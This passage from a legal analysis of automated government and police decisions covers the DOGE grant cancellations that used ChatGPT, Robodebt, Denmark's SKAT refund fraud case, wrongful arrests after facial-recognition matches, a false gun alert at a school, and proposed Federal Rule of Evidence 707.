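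The law therefore requires the official who holds a power to be the one who exercises it, and not merely to sign. In practice, the official must know what the list contains and how others compiled it, and be able to remove entries. McDonald reviewed the list only nominally, if at all, because he lacked both the information and the authority to judge DOGE's choices. Michael Wigley at HSBC was in the opposite position, having done the job without being formally appointed to it.

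If McDonald had studied the lists, rejected the entries he disagreed with and adopted the rest as his own choices, the cancellations would probably have survived this objection, whether or not ChatGPT was used, but they would still have faced the two constitutional objections.

### Speech and equal treatment

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing people for their views, and withdrawing a benefit can count as punishment even if they had no right to it. The government replied that it need not pay for every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument where Congress itself limited a programme, as when Congress barred family-planning funds from programmes that offered abortion. McMahon found no such limit here. NEH grants pay for the recipients' own work, not government speech, and Congress had expressly told the agency to support work on minority and tribal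 cultures. She found a second First Amendment violation because DOGE had treated grants as suspect for their association with President Biden.

Whether ChatGPT had classified a project correctly made no legal difference. The government violates the First Amendment when it acts against someone because of a view it believes they hold, even if they don't hold it. The orchestra with its concert tapes therefore had the same claim as a scholar whose work did concern racial exclusion.

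The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule that the government needs a very strong justification to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. Before using ChatGPT, Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", which he called "Detection Codes". ChatGPT then gave similar reasons in its answers. It marked a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with that answer under oath, saying the film focused on "a singular race".

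The clearest evidence comes from two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and residents of West Texas would read war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". Nobody at DOGE had compared the merit of any two projects, although the government said it was promoting merit and cutting waste.

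### The argument that ChatGPT made the classifications

The government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, made a grant's relation to DEI the test and copied ChatGPT's answers into its lists. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. He also admitted doing nothing to stop ChatGPT from applying the term DEI in a way that discriminated by race.

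She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. An agency therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that the model chose the criterion, or by asking the model a vague question, because the agency is responsible for leaving the term undefined. She did not decide who should bear the cost when a supplier's product is faulty, since the maker of ChatGPT was not a party to the case.

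### What the ruling leaves open

The process would have failed on the same grounds if Fox had read all the descriptions himself and marked the same projects. He would still have lacked authority, penalised people for their perceived views and sorted projects by race. McMahon similarly wrote that it did not matter whether DOGE, ChatGPT or DOGE using ChatGPT had attached the label. The judgment does not ban the use of chatbots in government. ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence, and because it let one person produce more than a thousand written reasons in very little time.

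The plaintiffs also claimed that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's decision if the agency did not reason properly about it. The judge did not decide this claim, because the plaintiffs had already won and because recent Supreme Court orders made it uncertain whether she had jurisdiction over it. The case therefore did not settle whether an agency acts arbitrarily when it asks a chatbot a question with an undefined term and relies on the answer.

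The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. McMahon's conclusions on jurisdiction and viewpoint discrimination look more vulnerable than the rest of the ruling. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders suggesting that many disputes over cancelled grants belong in a specialised court for money claims against the government, and McMahon had to explain at length why constitutional claims do not. Judges also disagree about viewpoint discrimination. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that, in a separate case over education grants, members of another appeals court seemed doubtful that such cuts violated the First Amendment. The finding that DOGE lacked authority does not depend on the viewpoint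 question, though the government could still argue that McDonald's testimony should have been heard at trial.

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices and not to redirect the funds because of them, but she did not order it to pay, so the grantees did not immediately receive their money. In August 2026 she had 2.5% of the funds held back for possible legal fees, less than the 15% the plaintiffs had requested. In a separate appeal, the American Council of Learned Societies is challenging the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to its *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

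### Robodebt: an averaging rule without a legal basis

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a formula to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for the year. The software divided this total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

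This works for someone with a steady wage but fails for someone who earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13. In the table, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, which is a simplified version of the real test.

| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
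| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | A$200 |
| False debt | None | 13 × A$200 = A$2,600 |

The person reported every fortnight correctly and owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of A$2,600. The agency often added a 10% recovery fee. Casual workers, students and people who moved in and out of work were especially likely to have uneven incomes and most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

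Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could require employers to provide payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency told the recipient about the mismatch and left that person to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. If the recipient did not respond or could not find the records, the agency used the average. This reversed the burden of proof, because the law required the government to show that a debt existed. In the online version that began in 2016, software could raise a debt before any official had examined the case.

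Robodebt's legal defect was its lack of evidence, not automation as such. An annual average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so neither a person nor a program could properly conclude from it alone that a debt was due. Unlike DOGE, Robodebt did have a rule that permitted automation. Australian social security law allowed the department to have computer programs make decisions and treated these as decisions of its most senior official. Without such a rule, an automated output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest a taxpayer owed was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

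The government conceded this in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized to pay an alleged debt. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft opinion, which the department never asked it to finalise.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had misled ministers and the ombudsman about the scheme's legality, and that ministers had failed to make proper enquiries. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It recommended a consistent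 legal framework for automation in government, under which agencies would publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions.

Under the scheme, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded the roughly A$751 million it had collected and cancelled the rest. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, in a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the claimants sought to reopen that settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, bringing compensation to A$587 million on top of the refunds and cancelled debts.

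Holding individuals responsible has been harder. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined in 2024 to investigate the six people referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, more than five years after the government conceded that the debts had no legal basis.

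## Denmark's tax refunds: why an automated payer lost its fraud claim

Between August 2012 and July 2015, Denmark's tax authority, then called SKAT, paid 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds, worth about DKK 12.1 billion (£1.4 billion), although none of the claimants was entitled to a refund. SKAT sued in London for fraud. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker of the Commercial Court dismissed every claim in which a defendant disputed liability, because SKAT had not paid in reliance on the false statements it complained of.

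A clerk at SKAT handled the refund claims by hand, without AI, but he worked so mechanically that the judge analysed his work by the same principles as a computer's. The case shows how an organisation can weaken its legal claims against others when nobody assesses its individual payments.

### How the refunds worked

Danish companies withheld 27% of each dividend as tax and paid it to SKAT. Some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, could claim this tax back under their countries' treaties with Denmark. Sanjay Shah, a British financier (not the Jayesh Shah who sued HSBC), and others organised share trades that led to thousands of such claims.

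In a cum-ex trade, the parties agree on a share sale on or before the day the company declares a dividend, but complete it after the date when the company identifies the shareholders it will pay. The sellers in these trades did not own the shares they sold, so they owed the buyers a payment in place of the dividend. The buyer's custodian, the firm that kept its account, recorded this payment in a credit note that resembled the record of a taxed dividend. An agent then sent the note to SKAT to reclaim the tax.

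Suppose the trade covered a million shares with a dividend of DKK 10 each. The note would show a gross dividend of DKK 10 million, tax of DKK 2.7 million and a net payment of DKK 7.3 million, and the agent would claim the DKK 2.7 million. But the buyer had not acquired any shares and Denmark had never taxed it, so there was nothing to refund.

### A clerk who did not assess the claims

Each claim contained SKAT's form, at least one credit note, proof of the client's tax status in their home country, a power of attorney and a cover letter. Sven Nielsen processed well over 90% of the claims that arrived this way. He had learned the job informally in the mid-1980s, worked without effective supervision and had never read SKAT's published legal guide. He checked that the papers were in order and the figures matched, then entered each claim into a computer system for SKAT to pay.

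Nielsen ignored the cover letters. The judge concluded that SKAT would have paid even if a letter had openly said that the client had received a compensation payment rather than a dividend.

The number of claims rose from 6,019 in 2010 to 16,374 in 2014, or about 70 each working day. Over the same period, SKAT's yearly payments under the scheme rose from DKK 223 million to DKK 4.1 billion. By 2015, Shah's trading model was fully automated. The claims in this case came to 75% of all the tax on the brewer Carlsberg's 2015 dividend. There was no evidence that anyone at SKAT was monitoring such trends.

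Nielsen's review was nominal, because judging claims was not part of his job.

### Where the fraud claim failed

English law calls the wrong that SKAT alleged deceit, or fraudulent misrepresentation. It has four main elements.

| What the claimant must prove | What happened in SKAT's case |
|---|---|
| The defendant was responsible for a false statement to the claimant | The documents did not make most of the statements SKAT alleged |
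| The defendant knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true | The judge found Shah dishonest in various ways, but did not accept that he thought SKAT was receiving false statements |
| The claimant relied on the statement | SKAT would have paid without it |
| The claimant lost money as a result | SKAT paid DKK 12.1 billion, but not because of the alleged statements |

The first element failed largely because SKAT's form did not require applicants to certify that they were entitled to a refund. SKAT argued that anyone who claims a refund implies that the conditions for it are met. Baker disagreed, reasoning that a claim is only a request and that SKAT could choose what information to demand. An older form had a space for the Danish company to certify that it had deducted the tax, but SKAT dropped this requirement when it simplified the form.

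In 2,938 of the claims, the cover letter may have stated that the company had withheld tax from the client's payment. That statement was false, but it could not have influenced Nielsen, who did not read the letters.

SKAT's choice of allegations may also have hurt its case. It alleged that applicants had made detailed statements about share ownership and dividends under Danish tax law, but not the simpler statement that the client was entitled to a refund. Baker remarked that evidence of SKAT's general trust in applicants might have helped if it had alleged the simpler one. Another organisation with equally weak checks might therefore do better if it framed its case differently.

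To test reliance, a court asks what the claimant would have done if the defendant had not made the statement. The judgment gives the example of diners who order a meal and thereby imply that they intend to pay. The waiter may not think about this, but would normally refuse to serve people who said they would not pay, and so relies on the implied statement. SKAT, by contrast, would have paid the refunds even without the defendants' statements.

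Nielsen's written statement said that he had known the requirements for a refund and understood the credit notes as evidence of share ownership. His answers under cross-examination convinced the judge that he had not really understood the requirements and had not needed to. This undermined the written case that SKAT's lawyers had based on his evidence. In the HSBC case, by contrast, Michael Wigley's oral evidence made up for a sparse documentary record.

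SKAT's fraud claim failed because it could not show that its payments depended on anyone believing the alleged statements. Carelessness alone would not have defeated the claim. The Commercial Court explained in its press summary that it is no defence to fraud that the victim should have spotted it, so a victim who carelessly believes a lie can still sue.

### When a computer can rely on a statement

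SKAT could have won even if no person had believed the statements. English law recognises what Baker called *systemic reliance*, in which an organisation relies on a statement through the design of its process. He gave the example of an online application with a box that the applicant must tick to make a certain statement. If the software rejects every application in which the box is empty, a false tick can deceive the organisation even though no employee reads it, because the people who designed the software decided in advance to rely on the statement.

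The principle was not entirely new. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), an English court had considered computer orders for cars that falsely claimed a fleet discount. Baker held that the principle also covers a clerk who checks boxes without thinking about what they mean. The clerk may even misunderstand the form, provided that the people who designed the process required the tick because of what it means.

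SKAT had another legal advantage. If a claimant proves that someone made a false statement likely to influence a decision, the court presumes that the statement influenced it. This presumption is especially hard to rebut when the statement was fraudulent. SKAT relied on it instead of presenting evidence about why it had designed the process as it did, and called none of the senior people who could have explained its reasons.

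The documents and the other witnesses' evidence contradicted this. In 2006 a French company linked to Deutsche Bank claimed DKK 405 million, about 56% of all the tax on a dividend from the telecoms company TDC, although TDC's website listed a different company as the owner of 88.2% of its shares. SKAT officials recognised that the usual documents did not show whether the claimant was entitled to a refund, and asked for more. SKAT paid the claim in 2007 after receiving further documents, but did not start requiring such information from every claimant.

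In February 2012, months before the first of the disputed claims, one of Nielsen's superiors wrote, "I dare not quantify our losses" from unjustified refunds. The judge called SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and concluded that SKAT paid even though it knew it was not receiving the statements it later complained about.

### Two payment systems compared

Two hypothetical tax authorities use software that pays refunds without human review. The first pays whenever a form is complete. The second has decided that only shareholders should receive refunds, and has built and documented its software accordingly.

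| | Pays on any complete form | Pays only if the applicant states a required fact |
|---|---|---|
| Question about ownership | None | "Did your client own these shares when the company declared the dividend?" |
| Rule in the software | Pay if every field contains an entry | Reject the claim unless the answer is yes |
| Record of the design | A list of the fields | A note that only owners are entitled, so the answer determines payment |
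| Result if the applicant doesn't claim ownership | Payment | Rejection |
| Evidence of reliance on a claim of ownership | None | The rule, the design note and logs of rejected claims |

A fraudster can take the second authority's money as easily as the first's by falsely answering yes. But the second authority can prove that it would not have paid without the false answer, so it has a much better chance of recovering its loss. It would still have to prove the other elements of deceit and find a defendant who can pay.

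If the authority added the question to the form, it would also need to make the software's decision to pay depend on the answer. It also needs to keep the version of the rule that was in force at the time. To prevent the loss, it would need to check the answer against independent evidence, such as records of who held the shares.

### Whether automation was to blame

The case is weak evidence that a human in the process would have helped. A clerk handled nearly every refund claim, yet Denmark still paid the refunds and lost the lawsuit. Weak controls caused the financial loss, and software with better rules might have limited it. For example, a program that added up the refunds claimed on each company's dividend could have flagged Carlsberg.

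The lack of human judgement still mattered in court, because an official who had assessed and believed the claims could have testified to relying on them. Without such a person, an organisation has to prove reliance through the design of its system, and SKAT had no evidence for that either.

By the time of the judgment, SKAT had recovered about DKK 3.6 billion, mostly through confidential settlements. It was also entitled to about DKK 2.45 billion from Syntax, one of the agents, which had not defended itself. The judge did not know whether Syntax had any assets. But SKAT's claims for unjust enrichment, which seek the return of money a defendant should not keep, also failed because they too relied on the alleged deception.

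### What law firms infer about AI

The judgment doesn't discuss AI. Later courts may not follow its comments on computers, because SKAT's argument about systemic reliance failed on the facts and the comments didn't decide the case. New Law Journal still describes them as rare judicial guidance. Clarke, in *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority*, expects the decision to influence deceit cases in which AI systems carry out financial or administrative decisions. Gailani and Martin (2025), in *Concealment, dishonesty & exploitation—but no fraud*, draw a lesson that has little to do with technology, which is that fraud is hard to prove even against a dishonest defendant.

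An organisation whose automated system has poor checks can still sue for fraudulent misrepresentation if the system depends on a particular statement. The law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) goes furthest and overstates the ruling by arguing that an inadequate automated or AI system "will be fatal" to such a claim. It also describes SKAT's process as largely automated and "programmed" to pay, although Nielsen entered the claims by hand. It gives sounder practical advice that a business wanting to claim that someone deceived its AI system must be able to explain how the system's design relies on the information it receives.

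That could be difficult with a trained model. Baker's account of systemic reliance depends on why the designers made payment conditional on a statement, but a model learns from past cases how much weight to give each piece of information, and its designers may never have considered the statement in question. An organisation that has kept the model could rerun the claim without the false statement. If the model then rejected the claim, that would be good evidence that the statement caused the payment, but a court would still have to decide whether this counts as reliance when nobody had intended payment to depend on the statement. An organisation could avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a fixed rule that rejects any claim without the required statement before it reaches the model.

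### The appeal and the criminal case

SKAT received permission to appeal in January 2026, according to Dechert. The Danish newspaper B.T. reports in *Danmarks erstatningssag mod Shah og co. berammet til foråret* (2026) that the Court of Appeal will hear the case from 9 to 16 March 2027. To win, SKAT will have to overturn the findings on both the statements and reliance, because either finding alone is enough to defeat its claims. The finding on reliance may be harder to overturn, because it rests on the trial judge's assessment of the evidence, which appeal courts are reluctant to disturb.

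Courts elsewhere have reached different results, though under other laws and on other evidence. A New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against other participants. In December 2024 a Danish court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison for defrauding the state of DKK 9 billion. The court accepted the prosecutors' case that the documents SKAT received were based on fiction, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026).

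Shah denies the fraud and says he used a loophole. His appeal against the conviction began in November 2026. B.T.'s *Sanjay Shahs forsvar har nyt kort på hånden i ankesag* (2026) reports that his lawyer is having the reasoning of the English judgment translated into Danish, and pointed the court to the passage describing SKAT's controls as flimsy. The Danish court expects to rule in spring 2027.

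## Police action on AI matches and alerts

On 14 July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, where someone had defrauded several banks. Police had found her through a facial recognition search. Lipps, who says she had never been to North Dakota, spent 163 days in custody.

A detective, a prosecutor and a judge all acted on Lipps's case before anyone detained her, so her arrest was not a fully automated decision. Any of them could have stopped it, but they approved it, and their approval may now protect the police from having to compensate her.

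### How a fake ID led to Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake ID at several banks in the Fargo area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud and ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. It returned "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", according to a West Fargo police statement quoted in Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. The picture it found was from Lipps's social media, according to the legal complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

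West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo's detectives at their request, although they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, a Fargo detective then compared the banks' surveillance video with Lipps's social media and her driving licence photo. Her public defender, Jay Greenwood, told the local radio station KFGO that the checking "kind of ended at that".

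Fargo's detectives also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance images as well as the ID photo. A fraudster can put a stranger's picture on a fake ID, so even a perfect match to the ID photo would have shown only whose picture was on the card.

The case reached the county prosecutor on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutor charged Lipps, and a judge issued a warrant and authorised her extradition. These dates come from the police timeline that Coen (2026) published in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

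Lipps reached the jail in Fargo 108 days after her arrest. The face match may not explain all of that time. According to her own complaint, Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences. Fargo police could not establish whether this or a dispute over extradition caused the delay. Her lawyers say they have seen an email notifying North Dakota officials of the arrest on the day it happened.

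Lipps could not pay the $100,000 bail in Fargo. The police chief said his department did not learn that she was in custody until 5 December, five weeks after she arrived. A week later her lawyer told the prosecutor about evidence in her favour, including bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The detective interviewed her on 19 December. Four days later he, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. She says she had lost her home and car by then.

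| Who could have stopped it | What they relied on | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo investigator | Clearview's result for the ID photo | Whether the surveillance images gave the same result |
| Fargo detective | That result, and his own comparison of faces | Where Lipps was when the crimes took place |
| Prosecutor | The police file | Whether anything except her face linked her to Fargo |
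| Judge | The case the prosecutor forwarded | The same |
| Tennessee authorities | The warrant | Very little, since extradition does not test guilt |
| Jail and prosecutor in Fargo | The warrant and the charges | Whether the detective knew she had arrived |

Checking Lipps's identity in Tennessee could not have helped, because she was the person named in the warrant. The prosecutor and judge may each have assumed from the previous approval that someone had already tested the match.

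### The police chief's defence, apology and new policy

The chief, Dave Zibolski, first defended the arrest. In March 2026 he pointed out that both the prosecutor and the judge had found *probable cause*, or reasonable grounds to believe that she had committed the crimes. "This is the criminal justice system at work," he said. He described the procedure accurately, but the prosecutor and judge were assessing what the police had given them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the police had investigated properly.

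On 24 March Zibolski admitted that the department had made mistakes. He apologised for any damage to the community's trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. He also said that Fargo's leadership had not known about West Fargo's system and would not have allowed its use. His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, later conceded that the investigation "could have been more complete" but added that prosecutors might refile the charges, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026).

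The day after the apology, the Fargo Police Department issued a written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Officers must treat a result only as a lead and may not use it as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause. They may send images only to approved state, regional and federal centres, and should send every image from the incident. They must record how many leads the search produced and what else supports the identification. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check for independent evidence.

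This policy would have prohibited the use of West Fargo's search, but it might not have prevented a similar mistake with an approved search. Its examples of further evidence include interviews, phone data and bank records, any of which might have cleared Lipps, but also a "review of open social media accounts". The Fargo detective reportedly did look at her social media, but this gave him only another comparison of her appearance. A supervisor who accepted such a comparison as independent evidence would be reviewing the case in name only. The policy also doesn't expressly require officers to tell the judge that a face search produced the suspect.

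### Why a face search yields candidates

Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for other faces. When a phone unlocks, the software compares its owner's face with one stored record. A police search compares an unknown face with every face in a database and returns the closest pictures. There is always a closest picture, even if the culprit isn't in the database. A threshold can remove weak matches, but a picture of an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit may still pass it.

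A very low error rate does not solve this problem when the database is large. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Each search would then produce, on average, one false match for every million pictures in the database. This error rate is illustrative and doesn't describe any real product.

| Pictures searched | False matches at 1 in a million | False matches at 1 in 100 million |
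|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (a city's arrest photos) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 10 million (a state's driving licences) | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion (pictures from the internet) | 10,000 | 100 |

If the search of driving licences also finds the culprit, it returns about eleven people, ten of them innocent. An officer who picked one at random would be right about 9% of the time. Trained examiners should do better than chance, but they are choosing among faces the software selected for their similarity. Showing only the top result would shorten the list, but that person could still be innocent.

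Even with an expected 0.5 false matches, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%, if the errors are independent. In reality, errors also depend on the image, and some people have relatives who look like them.

A smaller database produces fewer false matches but is more likely to omit the culprit. Clearview says its tool "generates leads" and does not make identifications. That description is right, but it also leaves the police responsible for everything they do with the output.

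### The police case for face searches

Police often have a clear picture of a suspect but no name. A face recognition search can give them a lead within minutes, and Fargo's policy also allows searches to identify trafficking victims and the dead. In 2018, police in Maryland used face recognition to identify the man who had killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper when he would not cooperate. He was already in custody, so a false match was very unlikely to lead them to arrest someone else.

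Broader figures from the New York Police Department show that its specialists received 9,850 requests in 2019 and returned 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder and 66 rape investigations. This suggests the technology is useful in serious cases. But a possible match doesn't necessarily solve a case, and the figures don't show how many suspects detectives would have found anyway.

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that agencies are adopting such tools so quickly that they have to rely on "vendor promises". Nate Freed Wessler is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants a ban on police use. He told A&E Crime + Investigation that he had counted 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States. He believes the true number is far higher, because police often don't tell judges or defence lawyers about a search. Neither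 Wessler's count nor New York's figures can show how often an arrest based on a match is wrong, because that would require the number of searches that led to an arrest.

### Two wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a false face match. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024, for $300,000 according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*. Because the case settled, no court decided whether a face match could justify an arrest.

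Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking in February 2023, lost her lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent the police intelligence unit a still from a petrol station's security camera, in which a hat hid part of the suspect's face. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff as the match, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court record did not explain how the investigator had ruled out the other 72.

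Another detective then put an eight-year-old photo of Woodruff into a line-up, and the victim picked her. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that they had the wrong person. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large tattoo on her arm, unlike the woman on the video. But Oliver believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and informed the magistrate, who replied that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. The officials who had approved the arrest within days had no equally quick way to cancel it. Woodruff was released that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges lasted until 7 March, almost three weeks longer.

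The line-up probably wasn't the independent evidence it appeared to be. The software had selected Woodruff because she resembled the woman on the video, so a witness who remembered that woman was likely to choose her too. Eric Rice, one of Lipps's lawyers, has criticised Fargo for not holding a line-up, but Woodruff's case suggests that a line-up might only have made the evidence against Lipps look stronger. Records of where Lipps was would have been a better test because they don't depend on her face.

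Detroit now forbids arrests based solely on a face search, or on a search combined only with a line-up.

### How a wrongly arrested person can lose in court

To win a claim for false arrest, Woodruff had to show that the police lacked probable cause, not just that she was innocent. Probable cause requires more than suspicion but far less than proof of guilt. If a magistrate approved the warrant, the officer normally has a complete defence.

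An exception applies if the officer misled the magistrate. The claimant must prove that the officer made a false statement or left something out, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the falsehood or omission affected the finding of probable cause. Judge Judith Levy found that Woodruff had not met this test. Oliver had Woodruff's criminal record, which mentioned a tattoo, and had seen no tattoo in the video. Leaving this out of the application "may have been negligent", Levy wrote, but negligence was not enough.

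Woodruff argued that a short visit to her home would have revealed the pregnancy. Levy replied that a court examines only what the officer wrote in the application, and that Oliver had no duty to look for evidence of innocence she didn't know about. This gives officers an incentive not to visit suspects, because an officer who visits and finds evidence of innocence may be liable for hiding it.

Officers have a second defence, *qualified immunity*, which protects them from paying damages for an unconstitutional arrest unless the law was already clear enough to give fair warning. This usually requires an earlier decision on similar facts. The defence has a reasonable purpose, since officers must act quickly and can't predict every change in the law. But it works badly for new technology, because the first claimants have no earlier decision to cite. If their cases settle, or a judge dismisses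 them on immunity alone, later claimants still have no decision to cite.

Levy did not decide whether the face search had undermined probable cause. The ACLU argued in a supporting brief that it had, but Woodruff chose not to adopt that argument. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that police may rely on a face match and a line-up. Levy found the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling, but added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway.

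The other officials are even harder to sue. Prosecutors generally have absolute immunity for deciding to bring charges, and judges for issuing warrants. Each approval therefore added an official who was immune, and the magistrate's signature gave the detective her main defence. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy, custom or failure to train its officers caused the violation. Woodruff agreed in November 2024 to drop Detroit from her case.

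A claimant can still obtain money without a favourable ruling. Detroit offered Woodruff a settlement before the decision, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but they did not reach an agreement. Her lawyer said she would appeal. In *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), the police also relied on a valid warrant and qualified immunity, but they withdrew their request for judgment in March 2024 and the case settled that year.

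### Lipps's lawsuit

Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026. She alleges false arrest and malicious prosecution, and accuses the city of failing to train and supervise officers who used face recognition. Fargo denies the allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

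Lipps's case against Heck may be stronger than Woodruff's was against Oliver. The complaint says Lipps differed from the woman on the video in build, facial features and tattoos. If Heck noticed these differences and left them out of his application, he may have misled the judge, but if he compared the pictures carelessly and saw a match, he may have been only negligent. The same distinction applies to his mistaken belief that West Fargo had searched the surveillance images, and much will depend on what he told the judge about that search.

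Lipps can also cite *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), in which the federal appeals court that covers North Dakota refused immunity to an officer who had ignored clear evidence of innocence. But that officer had made the arrest without a warrant, so Fargo can argue that the case is too different from Lipps's.

Zibolski's statements could help either side in the claim against the city. If his department's leaders did not know that detectives were using West Fargo's system, their supervision was poor. But the city can answer that it had no policy of using that system.

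Other courts may soon rule on similar facts. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that police relied on a false face match to accuse him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

In October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a student at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. A security system that scans camera footage for guns had flagged his empty crisp packet as a possible firearm. Unlike a face search, this alert did not identify anyone and required a response within minutes, so police had no time to collect phone or bank records.

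The school's principal wrote in a letter to families that the district's security staff had quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. But the principal had also received the alert and, apparently without realising it had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support.

The reviewers had the information and competence to judge the image, so their review was substantive. But their decision did not control what happened next, because the alert had already reached someone who could call the police. This put the reviewers on the loop rather than in it. If the system had alerted the principal only after the reviewers confirmed a weapon, the police would probably not have come. But waiting for that confirmation would delay the response to a real gun.

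A school that wants to warn staff immediately could mark each alert as unconfirmed and send any cancellation to everyone who received the alert. Before asking for armed officers, the caller should check the alert's current status and tell the police what it is. If officers are already on their way, someone needs to be able to radio them before they reach the student.

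## Machine-made findings as evidence: proposed Federal Rule 707

In a US federal trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an automated finding. If a human expert presents the finding, the judge first tests its reliability, and the other side can question the expert. But if a party presents the software's output without an expert, federal law doesn't clearly require either safeguard. In August 2025 the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to close this gap. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the proposal for the time being.

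### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. The table shows how they apply to an accountant who concludes that a manager embezzled money, and to software that reaches the same conclusion.

| Rule 702 requirement | What the accountant might show | What the software's user might show |
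|---|---|---|
| The specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge | She can explain patterns that a layperson would miss | The software detects such patterns |
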